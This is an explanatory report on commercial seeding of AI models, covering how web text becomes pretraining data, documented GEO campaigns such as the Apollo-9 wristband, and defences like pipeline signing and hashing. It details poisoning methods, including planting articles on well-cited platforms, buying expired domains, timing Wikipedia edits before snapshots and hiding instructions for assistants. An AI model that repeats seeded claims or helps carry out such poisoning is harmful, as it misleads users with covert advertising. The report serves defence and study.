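# Securing pretraining data against commercially motivated seeding

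## How web pages become training data, and what commercial seeding is

Commercial seeding is the practice of publishing text to make AI models favour a product, brand or seller. It can work on large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, because they are trained on text from the open web and often retrieve pages from it while answering. Developers first train these models to predict the next word across a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, most of which comes from web pages that almost anyone can write. Security researchers define poisoning as placing text in training data to change how the trained model behaves, so commercial seeding that reaches the corpus is a form of poisoning intended to increase sales.

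Software developers face a similar problem because they build programs out of components that strangers wrote. They have learned to record where each component came from, to sign it, and to trust some suppliers more than others. The same practices might protect a pretraining corpus, but that depends first on how much information about its sources the corpus still contains when training begins.

### From web page to model

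A web page might, for example, carry a ranking of air purifiers that the maker of the top-ranked one paid for. The page has an address, a byline, a date, a banner advertisement and some readers' comments. Few developers publish enough detail to trace such a page all the way into a model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, does in *Olmo 3* (2025), its paper on the open model of the same name.

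A crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves copies, fetches the page. Olmo 3 uses 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web. The snapshots run up to the end of 2024 and contain 252.6 billion documents. The archive stores the page's HTML, the code that a browser turns into a visible page, along with the page's address and the time of the visit. This preserves nearly everything the page disclosed about its source. The archive has no record of the payment, because the page never mentioned it, and the address identifies only the host, which may have thousands of authors.

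An extraction tool then strips out the code and menus, leaving plain text. Olmo 3 uses Resiliparse, which does not reliably recover details such as the publication date, according to *CORTEX* (2026). *CORTEX* also lists four well-known web corpora or pipelines (FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC) as extracting no page metadata. A byline or a small "sponsored" note survives only if the tool treats it as part of the article.

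The text extracted from a web page usually lacks banner advertisements, which any reader would recognise as advertising, but it keeps paid rankings. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl files and found no text advertisements, because the slots stay empty until a browser runs the page's scripts. Readers' comments are mostly kept, and they appear in the same running text as the article, with at most a user name to separate them from the site owner's words.

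Rules and small classifiers then discard most of what remains. Olmo 3's filters check each page's address against a blocklist of spam and adult sites, drop documents that are too short, too long, repetitive or full of symbols, and keep only English. This removes 84.6% of the documents and leaves 38.8 billion. The address is used only to exclude pages, so a page on an unlisted site passes this check no matter who runs the site.

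Deduplication comes next. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a piece of data. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a quite different one, so a computer can find exact copies among billions of pages by comparing their hashes. With a standard hash called SHA-256, the pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Olmo 3's pipeline cut 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion in the same way. It then removed near-copies, such as one article on several sites under different headers, and finally long passages that recur across pages, which left 9.7 billion documents.

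From each group of near-copies, Olmo 3 keeps the one with the latest crawl date. The surviving purifier article therefore carries the address of whichever site the crawler visited last. Deduplication removes the earlier copies and the record of how many there were, which improves the corpus but removes much of the evidence that could help identify sellers. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used such evidence to map a Chinese network of accounts that publish paid articles for AI assistants to find. The accounts shared recurring titles and published bursts of same-day posts about one brand. The pipeline in *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) instead removes near-copies only within each crawl snapshot, because its developers got better results on knowledge tests that way. A page that stays online can therefore enter the corpus once per crawl.

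Another classifier sorts the remaining pages into 24 topics, and a second gives each page a quality score. The quality classifier's training examples of good text were plain-language answers to questions and conversations with chatbots. It scores how a text reads and has no information about who published it. Many of the paid articles that Tang and colleagues collected are written as helpful replies to a buyer's question, and such articles may well score highly.

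In the mixing step, the institute decided how much of each kind of text to use. It trained many very small models on different mixtures, fitted a statistical model to their test results, and chose the mixture with the best predicted performance. The final corpus includes about 3.15 billion of the web documents, and pages with high scores can appear several times. Web pages supply 76% of its 5.93 trillion tokens, or word pieces. The institute does distinguish between sources at this step, but only by broad category, such as web pages, academic documents, code, and an encyclopedia.

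During pretraining, the model receives only the text of each page. The addresses, crawl dates and scores stay in the dataset's files. The finished model contains no list of the pages it was trained on. If the purifier article has any lasting effect, it is a slightly higher probability for one brand name after the words "the best air purifier is". In post-training, the developer uses example dialogues or human preferences to turn the pretrained model into an assistant, and usually knows the origin of this material much better than that of the web text. Post-training can weaken a seeded preference, as Graf and colleagues found in small models, but it does not restore any information about the source of the web text.

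Some developers also have a language model paraphrase web pages before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, about two-thirds of the planted claims that one brand beats another survived in new words. A paraphrased page no longer matches the hash of the original.

### Records that could travel with the text

Provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from and how it has changed since. For the purifier article, the record would start with the page's address and crawl date, list each filter the page passed through, and end with the final corpus file. Open projects such as Olmo 3 already document much of the later part of this record.

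A digital signature ties data to whoever holds a secret key. The signer computes a hash of the data and combines it with the key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed exactly those bytes. The signature does not show whether the data is true or whether somebody paid for it.

An attestation is a signed statement about a piece of data or a processing step that others can check. For example, a developer might attest that a certain version of a filter turned a file with one hash into a file with another. A chain of such statements lets outsiders detect a swapped or altered file, but only from the first signature onward. If the crawler's operator signs first, the chain will accurately record that the website served the paid ranking, but not that someone paid for it.

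### What counts as commercial seeding

The wider trade is called generative engine optimization (GEO). *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026) defines it as shaping web content, site access and a brand's wider presence so that AI systems retrieve, cite or name the brand. Brands, search agencies and public relations teams practise it. The term dates from a 2023 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues, who found that adding citations, quotations and statistics to a page raised its share of a generated answer by 30% to 40%. Commercial seeding is the part of GEO that involves publishing text, so it does not include other GEO practices such as opening a website to a crawler.

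Seeders write for the model and don't need human readers. On Bilibili, one of the platforms that Tang and colleagues studied, the median account in the network had nine followers. Ordinary marketing is written for people, so an old advertisement that happens to end up in a corpus doesn't count as seeding.

Commercial seeding and sabotage have different goals. Graf and colleagues distinguish attackers who want to steer a model's users from attackers who want to make the model itself worse, for example by having it produce nonsense on certain topics. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts how trolls did something of the second kind to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company shut down after 16 hours online. A seller needs the model to keep working, because a recommendation is worth money only while users trust the assistant that gives it.

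Political propaganda is closer to commercial seeding, since it also tries to influence users through the model and can use the same technique. Graf and colleagues were inspired by propaganda campaigns and tested the method with brand comparisons such as Boeing against Airbus. A government may pay for influence that never earns anything back, but a seller will probably stop once seeding costs more than it brings in. A defence that only makes seeding more expensive may therefore work better against sellers than against states.

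Sources disagree about where honest marketing ends and manipulation begins. Li, Shao and colleagues argue in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) that the two differ in intent but share a mechanism. A manipulative page may contain no false statements, and the statistics and citations it accumulates are also marks of good writing. Wen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Position* (2026), distinguish the two by truthfulness. They argue that honest and malicious practitioners seek the same visibility, but the honest ones keep to claims that readers can verify, while the malicious ones invent figures and endorsements. Google's guide for website owners encourages useful first-hand content and discourages "inauthentic mentions". It treats mass-produced pages for every variant of a query as spam when their main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI responses. Google's spam policies have expressly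 covered AI answers since May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Tang and colleagues apply the Chinese rule that advertising must be identifiable, under which an unlabelled article promoting a client is covert advertising even if it is accurate.

Suppose every sentence in the purifier article is true, but the page does not mention the payment. The article passes a test of truth but fails a test of disclosure. A test of intent requires knowing what the agency had in mind, and extracted text contains no record of intent or payment. Sellers also have a fair case, since a small manufacturer with a good product has good reason to describe it clearly where the description will end up in training data, and a corpus without such pages would contain less about what people can buy.

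### Two routes into an answer

Seeded text can reach an answer through training, as above, or through retrieval. In retrieval, the assistant searches the web when the user asks a question, and the model reads the resulting pages before it answers, without being trained on them. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewrote seller-controlled sources used for retrieval and raised the rate at which flawed products were recommended by up to 83.2 percentage points.

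Developers use separate crawlers to collect training text and to answer live questions. OpenAI's GPTBot collects possible training text, and its OAI-SearchBot is for search. A website can block either one in its robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers may visit. If a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. PPC Land's *Anthropic clarifies what its three web crawlers do* explains that a site can block ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, and remain open to the bots that serve live questions.

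Seeding can also influence a model's answers within days through retrieval, but it takes longer through training. The web crawls used to train Olmo 3 stop at the end of 2024, and the model's report dates from December 2025, so an article published in January 2025 could reach only a later model through such crawls.

Defending the corpus, whether by signatures, source rankings or filters, affects only training, so the purifier article can be removed from the corpus and still appear in search results. However, training may also influence search indirectly. Rijo reports on 27 ChatGPT conversations that a consultant examined in July 2026. In 21 of them, the model's first search query already named a brand that the user had not typed. Brands named in such queries reached the answer 68.9% of the time, against 2.1% for brands that appeared only in the retrieved pages. The sample is tiny, but the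 brand names in the queries most likely came from training. If so, a preference in the corpus also biases what the assistant searches for.

### Why sellers keep trying, and what it costs them

A recommendation that a model learns brings in customers for as long as the model is in use, and each new model gives sellers another chance. Trying takes little effort. Graf and colleagues set up test copies of WordPress, the most common platform for comments, with default settings, and automated tools posted to them without logging in. A seller who fails loses little, and can leave the page up or reword it and wait for the next crawl. The Chinese network has been persistent. Its larger niche clients' longest campaigns ran for a median of 196 days, and the number of active accounts did not fall after national television exposed the trade in March 2026. The network did shift from rankings to other kinds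 of article, but Tang and colleagues caution that a change in what clients ordered, rather than a reaction to the exposure, could explain this.

Some simple arithmetic captures the seller's position. Let p be the inclusion probability, the chance that one seeded passage ends up in the final corpus. A seller who makes N attempts gets N × p passages in on average, so to get n passages in, the seller needs about

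N = n / p.

With n = 250 and p = 0.001 (roughly the order of magnitude that Graf and colleagues estimate for comments), seeding takes 250,000 attempts on average. Someone who wants a single passage included and makes 1/p independent attempts still fails about 37% of the time, but for hundreds of passages the number of attempts needed is usually close to the average.

Now add a defence that removes a share r of the seeded passages that would otherwise have got in. The number of attempts rises to

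N = n / (p(1 − r)).

If the defence removes 90% of attempts (r = 0.9), the seller needs 2.5 million attempts instead of 250,000, so seeding costs ten times as much but is still possible. If success is worth m times what it cost before the defence, seeding becomes unprofitable only when r exceeds 1 − 1/m. For a reward of 100 times the original cost, the defence must remove more than 99% of attempts.

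The formula treats attempts as independent and r as fixed, and both assumptions can fail. A filter that detects one template removes every article built on it, which favours the defender. A seller who learns what the filter catches can write articles that avoid it, which lowers r over time. This does not always happen. When Graf and colleagues had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from openly released filters, the comments' survival did not improve significantly. However, those filters were designed to catch poor text rather than promotion.

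An agency that already earns its fee from live search will publish its articles whether or not they reach a training corpus, so raising the number of attempts needed will hardly deter it. A defence still reduces how much seeded text gets in. If the agency publishes M articles, about M × p × (1 − r) of them enter the corpus, so a 90% defence (r = 0.9) cuts the seeded text to a tenth even though the agency never notices.

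## Who seeds the web for AI models, and what has been documented

Most public evidence of commercial seeding concerns live search, because the effects appear within hours and anyone can check them by asking a chatbot. Much of this evidence comes from China, where companies such as Baidu run both an AI assistant and a publishing platform that the assistant draws on.

### Buyers, prices and placement

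Most buyers sell ordinary goods and services. Tang and colleagues attribute 466,357 paid articles to 1,985 accounts in the Chinese network they mapped. Among the articles for lesser-known clients, 96% promoted ordinary commerce, led by consumer goods (36%), followed by health products, financial services, beauty and education. In *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (Beijing Youth Daily, 北京青年报, 2026), Wang Dingtao, an official of a Beijing trade alliance, says that many customers are small or new brands that cannot afford advertising on the big platforms and that AI models rarely pick up unaided. Makers of health products and cosmetics also buy, because their margins are high and product standards are loose. GEO agencies use the method to promote themselves too. When Tang and colleagues asked assistants to name a good GEO vendor, 21 of 25 answers included at least one vendor that the network promotes.

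Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, surveyed 13 GEO providers. Most offered to monitor assistants' answers about a client and to write or rewrite content, and fewer than half advertised spreading that content across many platforms. Entry prices ran from $29 to $2,500 a month for English-market providers, and from $280 a year to $1,130 a month for Chinese ones. Lv, in *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*, reports that a seller quoted 3,600 yuan ($522) per keyword per quarter and promised that the client would appear in several models' recommendations within seven working days.

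Nobody seems to know how large the trade is. The research firm iiMedia put the Chinese market at 34.9 billion yuan in 2025, while *中国GEO行业市场发展报告2026* (Analysys 易观分析, 2026) put it at 250 million, about 140 times less. The two firms are presumably counting different things.

A GEO company employee told Beijing Youth Daily that agencies pay news sites to run their text, because models give established media more weight, and also post through self-publishing accounts on large portals, which are cheaper and accept material that news sites reject. Tang and colleagues found that citation rates varied by platform. Among accounts that had published for the clients in one of their tests, assistants cited 13 of 62 on Baijiahao, Baidu's own platform, but only 4 of 391 on the video site Bilibili.

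To show that a campaign worked, an agency asks the assistants a set of questions before and after it, and counts it as a success if the brand was missing at first and appears later. This is weak evidence, because a brand can appear by chance. Tang and colleagues put each question to each assistant three times, and in 29% of cases only some of the three answers named the client. They also found no relation between how many articles a client had published and how often assistants named it.

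### The Apollo-9 wristband

China's state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), aired the best-known case on 15 March 2026 in its annual consumer-rights programme. CCTV's own account appears in Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”*. An industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System on a shopping site and entered details of a fictitious smart wristband, the Apollo-9. The program wrote more than ten promotional articles, with invented user feedback and a first-place industry rating, and posted two of them to accounts the insider had prepared.

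Two hours later the insider asked a chatbot about the Apollo-9 by name. It repeated invented features such as "quantum entanglement sensing" and concluded that the wristband suited older users. Its source was one of that morning's articles. Over three days the insider published 11 more articles: eight "expert reviews", two industry rankings and a user review. Two chatbots then listed the Apollo-9 near the top when the insider asked for smart health wristbands in general.

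The second result is more impressive because a request for recommendations put the Apollo-9 in competition with real products, whereas a question about it by name could turn up only planted pages. Some coverage conflates the two steps. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, reports that two models recommended the wristband within hours, but CCTV reported that this took three days and 13 articles.

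According to Huanqiu, the operator of the Liqing system, whom CCTV calls Li, said on camera that everyone working in GEO was "poisoning", and that every business liked it and hoped its rivals wouldn't do it. A firm that ranked first in Beijing would want to call itself first in northern China. Li also offered to smear competitors. In Li's example, phone makers compete for five or ten places in an answer and may each spend over a hundred million yuan a year on advertising, so a few million for poisoning adds little. Demand had also revived obscure websites, some of which now publish hundreds of paid articles a day at a few tens of yuan each. Another seller, Wang, claimed more than 200 clients and said the work never ends because the assistants' algorithms change weekly.

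The timing shows that the Apollo-9 reached the chatbots through retrieval. The correction was also quick. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* reports that a day after the broadcast, some users still got the recommendation, but most chatbots had begun responding that the product was not real. CCTV staged the demonstration and did not name the chatbots. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, places the demonstration within a wider state campaign about "AI poisoning". Other testers have since produced similar effects with better controls.

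### What reporters and researchers found afterwards

The trade began before March, and OECD's *AI-Generated Content Embeds Undisclosed Ads and Exposes Personal Data in China* (2025) had already recorded Chinese investigations of it the previous November. In June 2026 Beijing Youth Daily reported that the business had continued and that the exposure had made more people aware of it. Sellers who once offered to influence a model's answers now offered "source management" or better "cognitive accuracy" for a brand. The newspaper also described a little-known liquor brand that used small websites to claim a higher score than Moutai and Wuliangye, China's most famous spirits, and then appeared in several assistants' top-ten lists. It did not trace how the claims reached the assistants, though retrieval is likelier than training for such an obscure brand.

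The data of Tang and colleagues include a campaign in which a bicycle brand had 188 accounts publishing 1,185 articles, many of them ranking it as the "king" above four "queens". Baidu's assistant repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs. Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles, so this influence also came through retrieval. In early September 2026 the campaign adapted, largely dropping its rankings within days. Many of the new articles warned readers that rankings and AI answers were misleading, then explained the brand's "real" standing.

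Citing a GEO executive, Caixin Global reports that listed companies and their public relations firms meet with GEO vendors before earnings releases. The vendors record how assistants currently answer likely investor questions, write articles that support the company's preferred story, and publish them where assistants will find them. They charge about 50,000 yuan a quarter, or 20,000 to 30,000 a month, and guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask an AI about the results will see the tailored version. Some clients pay to bury bad coverage, and others pay to plant damaging claims about a competitor. Caixin attributes the effect on assistants' answers to retrieval.

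That guarantee is a sales claim, and the closest independent evidence gives some reason to doubt it. Tang and colleagues asked assistants whether a stock-advisory firm, a client of the network, was reliable. Of 25 answers, 19 mentioned the firm's regulatory penalty, although the network had published articles defending the firm. The test doesn't settle the matter, because a penalty on public record is probably harder to keep out of answers than a disappointing quarter.

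### Reddit, a hot-dog contest and 50,000 invented statistics

Outside China the evidence is more scattered. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports on r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs. Its moderators said that sellers of peptides (short protein fragments, often sold through a grey market) and hormone replacement therapy were covertly posting there for chatbots to pick up. The moderators stopped accepting new posts on both subjects. They blamed AI search engines that pull answers from Reddit, which is retrieval rather than pretraining. Their statement is good evidence that sellers were trying to influence chatbots, but it doesn't measure whether any chatbot's answers changed.

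A single page can shape a chatbot's answer when nobody else has written on the subject. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article about a fictional hot-dog-eating contest for technology reporters, in which he took first place. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says Google and ChatGPT were repeating the result within 24 hours. This case also involved retrieval. The Tyee's *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a different technique, in which companies hide instructions that tell an assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

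The largest experiment by volume comes from Metehan Yesilyurt, who has a commercial interest in the subject as an employee of Peec AI, a GEO firm that sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers. *Publish stats, get cited* (Yesilyurt, 2026) describes a website launched in March 2026, three months before Yesilyurt joined the firm. A language model invented the site's 50,000 pages of statistics on marketing and web technology in one day, and 15,000 ranked lists were added later. The total cost was about $50. Google soon dropped nearly all of the site from its results, but ChatGPT kept sending visitors, with more than 10,000 sessions in seven months.

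Yesilyurt attributes this to retrieval, and the server records support that. Over 30 days, about 72,000 requests came from ChatGPT-User, the agent that opens pages while ChatGPT is answering someone. Bots made more than 600,000 requests in total, but Yesilyurt does not say how many came from training crawlers. The site promoted no product, so it was a test of the method rather than actual commercial seeding. The most worrying result for a training corpus is that more than 330 other sites now link to the site, including those of Shopify and DHL, and Yesilyurt says its numbers appear in an academic paper and a bank's investment research. A developer who excluded the original site would still collect its false figures from reputable publishers.

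### The made-up concept, and the topics that failed

Liu and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, ran the most careful test. They invented a "Cactus Gravity Protocol" for spacecraft fuel tanks, with a fictitious institute and precise figures that appeared nowhere else online, and posted articles about it on nine platforms that AI search tools often cite. Within seven days, eight of ten tools had cited the articles. After a tool first cited them, on average 63% of its answers cited them and 32% repeated a planted detail.

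Two other topics in the same experiment did much worse: the opinion that AI will replace junior programmers within five years, and an invented ergonomic keyboard. Only three tools cited planted articles on each topic. After the first citation, 36% of answers about the keyboard cited a planted article, but fewer than 5% repeated its distinctive claims. For the opinion, the figures were 19% and 4%, probably because a large existing debate diluted it. The keyboard result should interest sellers more, because it suggests that a tool can cite an advertiser's page and still leave out the sales pitch.

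In a second round, the researchers tried ten more invented topics with three posts each, and nine worked. The exception was an aroma storage box, which no tool cited or repeated, apparently because the tools misread its name. Several commercial topics did well. For example, almost half the answers about an invented snack shop contained a planted detail. DeepSeek cited nothing in either round. Qwen never cited the Cactus Gravity Protocol, though it did cite the keyboard.

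Where articles were published mattered more than how many there were. In five matched comparisons, the article on a frequently cited platform always appeared before the matching article on a rarely cited one. The best of the rarely cited platforms needed 20 posts to get any response, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site got no citations within a week. On a single well-cited platform, a topic with 20 articles got about five times as many citations as a topic with one. After the researchers deleted the original articles at 11 days, some tools continued to cite them.

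In one test purchase, a vendor charged $14 and put 13 posts about an invented imaging technique on five platforms within 28 minutes of payment. An hour later, Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, cited one of the posts and repeated its planted terms. This result comes from a single purchase, and invented topics are easier to seed because few or no other pages compete with them.

The probe by Tang and colleagues is a better guide to real markets. They asked assistants to recommend products in categories where the network was active. Accounts in the network wrote 4.5% of the retrievable pages that the assistants cited. Up to 20% of the pages named the client in question, though that share includes genuine coverage. In a second set of questions, answers named the network's clients 52% of the time, compared with 68% for the category leaders. Some clients appeared in nearly every answer, while others,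 such as sellers of cat food and air conditioners, almost never did. These figures are associations, since some clients would have appeared without any paid articles.

### No confirmed case through pretraining

None of these investigations confirms that commercial seeding changed a deployed model through pretraining, and no such case appears to be on the public record. When investigators could trace how seeded content reached a model's answers, it came through retrieval. Liu and colleagues excluded training-data poisoning from their study, and Tang and colleagues questioned only assistants that were searching the web.

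The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that seeding through pretraining doesn't happen. An outsider can trace a retrieved page because the assistant links to it, but a preference learned in training comes with no link. To confirm a case, a developer would need to find the seeded articles in its corpus and compare the model with one trained without them. Outsiders could at best turn search off and check whether a new model favors a brand more than the old one did. In their first set of questions, Tang and colleagues found that assistants named the client in 15% of answers even when no cited page mentioned it. Those mentions may have come from training, from pages the assistant read but did not cite, or from the client's genuine reputation.

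Sellers also have little reason to target training data, given how the trade measures success. An agency that promises results in seven working days can deliver them only through retrieval. Lian Yunbo, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, nevertheless warned in Beijing Youth Daily of a "synthetic consensus", in which models retrieve, cite and eventually train on masses of generated text that appears to come from many independent sources but comes from only one.

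Prices from these cases give a rough idea of what seeding a corpus might cost. The earlier example needed 250,000 attempts to get 250 passages in, or 2.5 million against a defence that stops 90% of them. At the rate Liu and colleagues paid, about a dollar a post, that would cost roughly $270,000 without the defence and $2.7 million with it. At Yesilyurt's cost per page, it would cost about $200 without the defence and $2,000 with it. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, because the example's inclusion probability was for comments on other people's sites. Yesilyurt's pages shared one web address, so a single blocklist entry would remove them all. Posts scattered over several large platforms cost more, but a developer cannot block them without losing everything else on those platforms.

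### The industry's defence

Practitioners argue that GEO is legitimate and that only part of the industry abuses it. An article on FINET, a Hong Kong financial news site, distinguishes firms that supply true, complete and consistent information so that AI models understand a brand correctly from firms that mass-produce content to control rankings. It calls demand for the first kind entirely reasonable, because consumers increasingly get their information from AI. Yue Qi, a product executive quoted in Beijing Youth Daily, uses the term "white-hat GEO" for work that avoids false or junk information and does not exploit technical loopholes. Analysys warns clients that attempts to deceive AI will eventually backfire.

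The argument is somewhat persuasive, particularly for small makers whose products nobody else describes. But honest and dishonest agencies both deliver brand mentions in AI answers. FINET concedes that both approaches can raise mentions in the short term, so a client who checks only the answers cannot tell which approach its agency used. Tang and colleagues add that a brand may not know how its agency distributes the articles.

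In Beijing Youth Daily, Wang advises brands to stop piling up promotional articles and instead publish patents, test reports, official white papers and independent evaluations. Such documents can still be one-sided, but a test report on a manufacturer's website has an identifiable publisher, whereas many accounts in the Chinese network used names that made them look like news outlets.

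## The case for signing and attesting the data pipeline

When journalists or researchers expose a network of paid articles, a model developer needs to know which of those articles are in its corpus and which models were trained on them. A software company has the same problem when a component it uses turns out to be malicious, and it can find the affected products quickly if it has kept good records. Advocates of signing want model developers to treat data the way careful software builders treat components, by recording where each file came from, signing every processing step, and refusing to train on files whose records are missing or wrong.

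Signing and attesting the data pipeline would stop attacks that swap text after somebody has approved it. It would not stop a seller from publishing an advertisement that a crawler then collects, but it would make the advertisement much easier to find and remove later.

### What software builders record and sign

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, 2025) is a public specification that grades how well a software producer can show where its product came from. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, has two tracks. The Build track, whose levels are listed on SLSA's *Build* page, covers turning source code into a finished package. Level 0 requires nothing. Level 1 requires a record of how the producer built the package, which mainly helps to catch mistakes. At Level 2, a hosted build platform must generate and sign that record, so others can detect changes made after the build.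 Level 3 requires a hardened platform to protect against tampering during the build.

The Source track covers the code itself. In SLSA version 1.2, Level 2 of this track covers the history and provenance of each revision, and Level 3 covers the continuous enforcement of technical controls. The code's owner defines the proper process, and SLSA lets users check whether a revision followed it. Two more tracks are in development. The Build Environment track will help detect tampering with the machines that run a build, partly by requiring hardware-level checks. The Dependency track is more relevant to seeding because it covers components that outsiders wrote. SLSA's *What's new* page for the working draft describes it as a way to measure and reduce the risk from those components.

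SLSA sets the requirements, and other tools produce and check the records. An attestation in the in-toto format identifies a file by its hash and attaches signed claims to it. In-toto also lets a pipeline's owner specify who may carry out each step and in what order, and check that they did so, as Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller explain in *Atlas* (2025). Sigstore issues signing credentials and keeps a public transparency log of signatures. People can add entries to the log, but nobody can remove one unnoticed. The log's software hashes the entries in groups, then hashes those hashes, and so on until a single hash remains. Anyone who has kept an earlier copy of that hash can check that the log still contains everything it did then. A developer who used such a log for its data collection records couldn't secretly rewrite them later.

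All of this carries over to data fairly directly. Build Level 1 would require a list of the crawl snapshots, filter versions and settings used to build the corpus, much of which the Olmo 3 team already publishes. At Level 2, the computing cluster that processes the data would sign a record of every file it writes. At Level 3, the engineers who write the filters could not alter a run in progress or use its signing key. The Source track would apply to filter code, blocklists and the mixing recipe, so a developer could see who took a domain off the blocklist and when. The Dependency track would apply to crawls and datasets from other organisations. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) points out that SLSA and Sigstore largely do not cover data lineage, so developers would have to work out the details themselves.

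### One crawl file, from download to training

Suppose a developer downloads a crawl file of 40,000 pages, one of which is the paid ranking of air purifiers. The table follows the file through four steps, with each hash shortened to four characters. The filter removes pages at the same rate as Olmo 3's. For brevity, the example omits deduplication, whose attestation would look similar but list many input files.

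| Step | Input | What the attestation records | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | The archive's copy | Archive, snapshot, time of download | 7c1e |
| Extraction | 7c1e | Extraction tool, its version and settings | b920 |
| Filtering | b920 | Hashes of the filter code and blocklist; 40,000 pages in, 6,160 out | 03fd |
| Mixing | 03fd and thousands of other files | Mixing recipe, sampling weights, random seed | e5a8 |

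The service that performs each step signs the attestation for it. Before training starts, a checking program (the gate) hashes the final file again and follows the chain back to the download. If a contractor has added 500 articles to the mixed file, its hash is no longer e5a8 and the gate rejects it. The gate also rejects a file that went straight from extraction to mixing, because the policy requires filtering in between. It rejects a filtering record that is signed with an employee's personal key or lists an unapproved version of the blocklist. The purifier ranking passes every check because it was already on the web page when the crawler downloaded it.

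Tan and colleagues propose a gate of this kind for datasets, models and software packages. It can allow, block or quarantine an item, and it writes an audit record each time. For a training run, the signed claims would cover the versions and hashes of the datasets, the sampling policy, the code, the software environment and the main training settings. The gate can also handle unsigned items. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and comes in a file format that can run code when opened. The gate quarantines it and lists what the supplier would have to fix. Tan and colleagues have not yet measured how much the gate slows a pipeline or how often it would quarantine harmless items. The rate of needless quarantine matters more for web text, since almost none of it is signed by its author. A developer would have to accept the crawl operator's signature instead,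 or quarantine nearly everything.

### Expired domains

Some image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, because copying hundreds of millions of images would be expensive and legally risky. Each user downloads the images from the original websites, so an attacker can change what later users receive after the curator has seen the content. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning.

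The attack exploits expired domain names. When an owner stops paying for a domain, anyone can buy it and put new content at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues checked which domains in popular image datasets had expired and what they would cost. For $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in any of the datasets. For $1,000, the share ranged from at least 0.01% in some of the newest datasets to at least 0.61% in FaceScrub, a small collection of celebrity faces from 2014. Collecting COYO-700M took nearly a year, so on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

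The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests to find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They served no images to those users and instead tested the effect of poisoning on their own copy of a dataset. Replacing 1,000 of about 400 million images made the trained model mislabel a chosen picture in 60% of cases. In a second test, they made an image safety filter flag harmless pictures as unsafe in 90% of cases. They searched two datasets for signs of earlier attacks like this and found none.

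The defence is to publish a hash with each file's address. The user's software then discards any downloaded file whose hash doesn't match. This stops the attack completely, but it also discards files that changed harmlessly, such as pictures a website has resized. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Looser hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can design a different picture that still matches. Six datasets now publish exact hashes, and the most popular download tool can check them.

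Reviewers of the paper objected that the attack works only where standard protections are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked them, and that three new ones had come out without hashes since they first published their results. This exchange tends to support signing, because the remedy was long established and easy to apply, yet hardly anyone had used it.

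A seller could use the same method by buying the lapsed domain of a respected review site and posting its own ranking at an address a curator had approved. The method works less well against text corpora like Olmo 3's. Common Crawl distributes the stored pages themselves, so a change of owner after the crawl doesn't affect the copy a developer downloads. But if the domain changes hands before the next crawl, the archive collects the new owner's text, and there is no approved original to compare it with.

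### Edits just before a snapshot

Wikipedia is a common source of training text, and it asks developers to use its regular snapshots rather than crawl the live site. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever an article contained when the software copied it. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for timing an edit to exploit this.

The timing is easy to predict. The software copies English Wikipedia twice a month, in a fixed order and at a steady pace, and Wikimedia publishes live progress reports. From the previous snapshot, the researchers could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when the software would reach a given article. About 32% of the reversals they studied came more than an hour after the edit. From these figures, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages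 they examined, the estimates ran from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that editing limits and account bans would keep a real attacker well below these shares. A seller would need only a few articles about its product category.

One defence is to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker has to keep an edit in place for the whole snapshot. If moderators take an average time Δ to remove a bad edit and the snapshot takes a time T, the share of articles protected is about

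1 − Δ/T.

With Δ = 2.5 hours and T = 24 hours, that is about 90%. Wikipedia could also delay each snapshot and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Extending this delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, so a fifth as many would remain in the snapshot.

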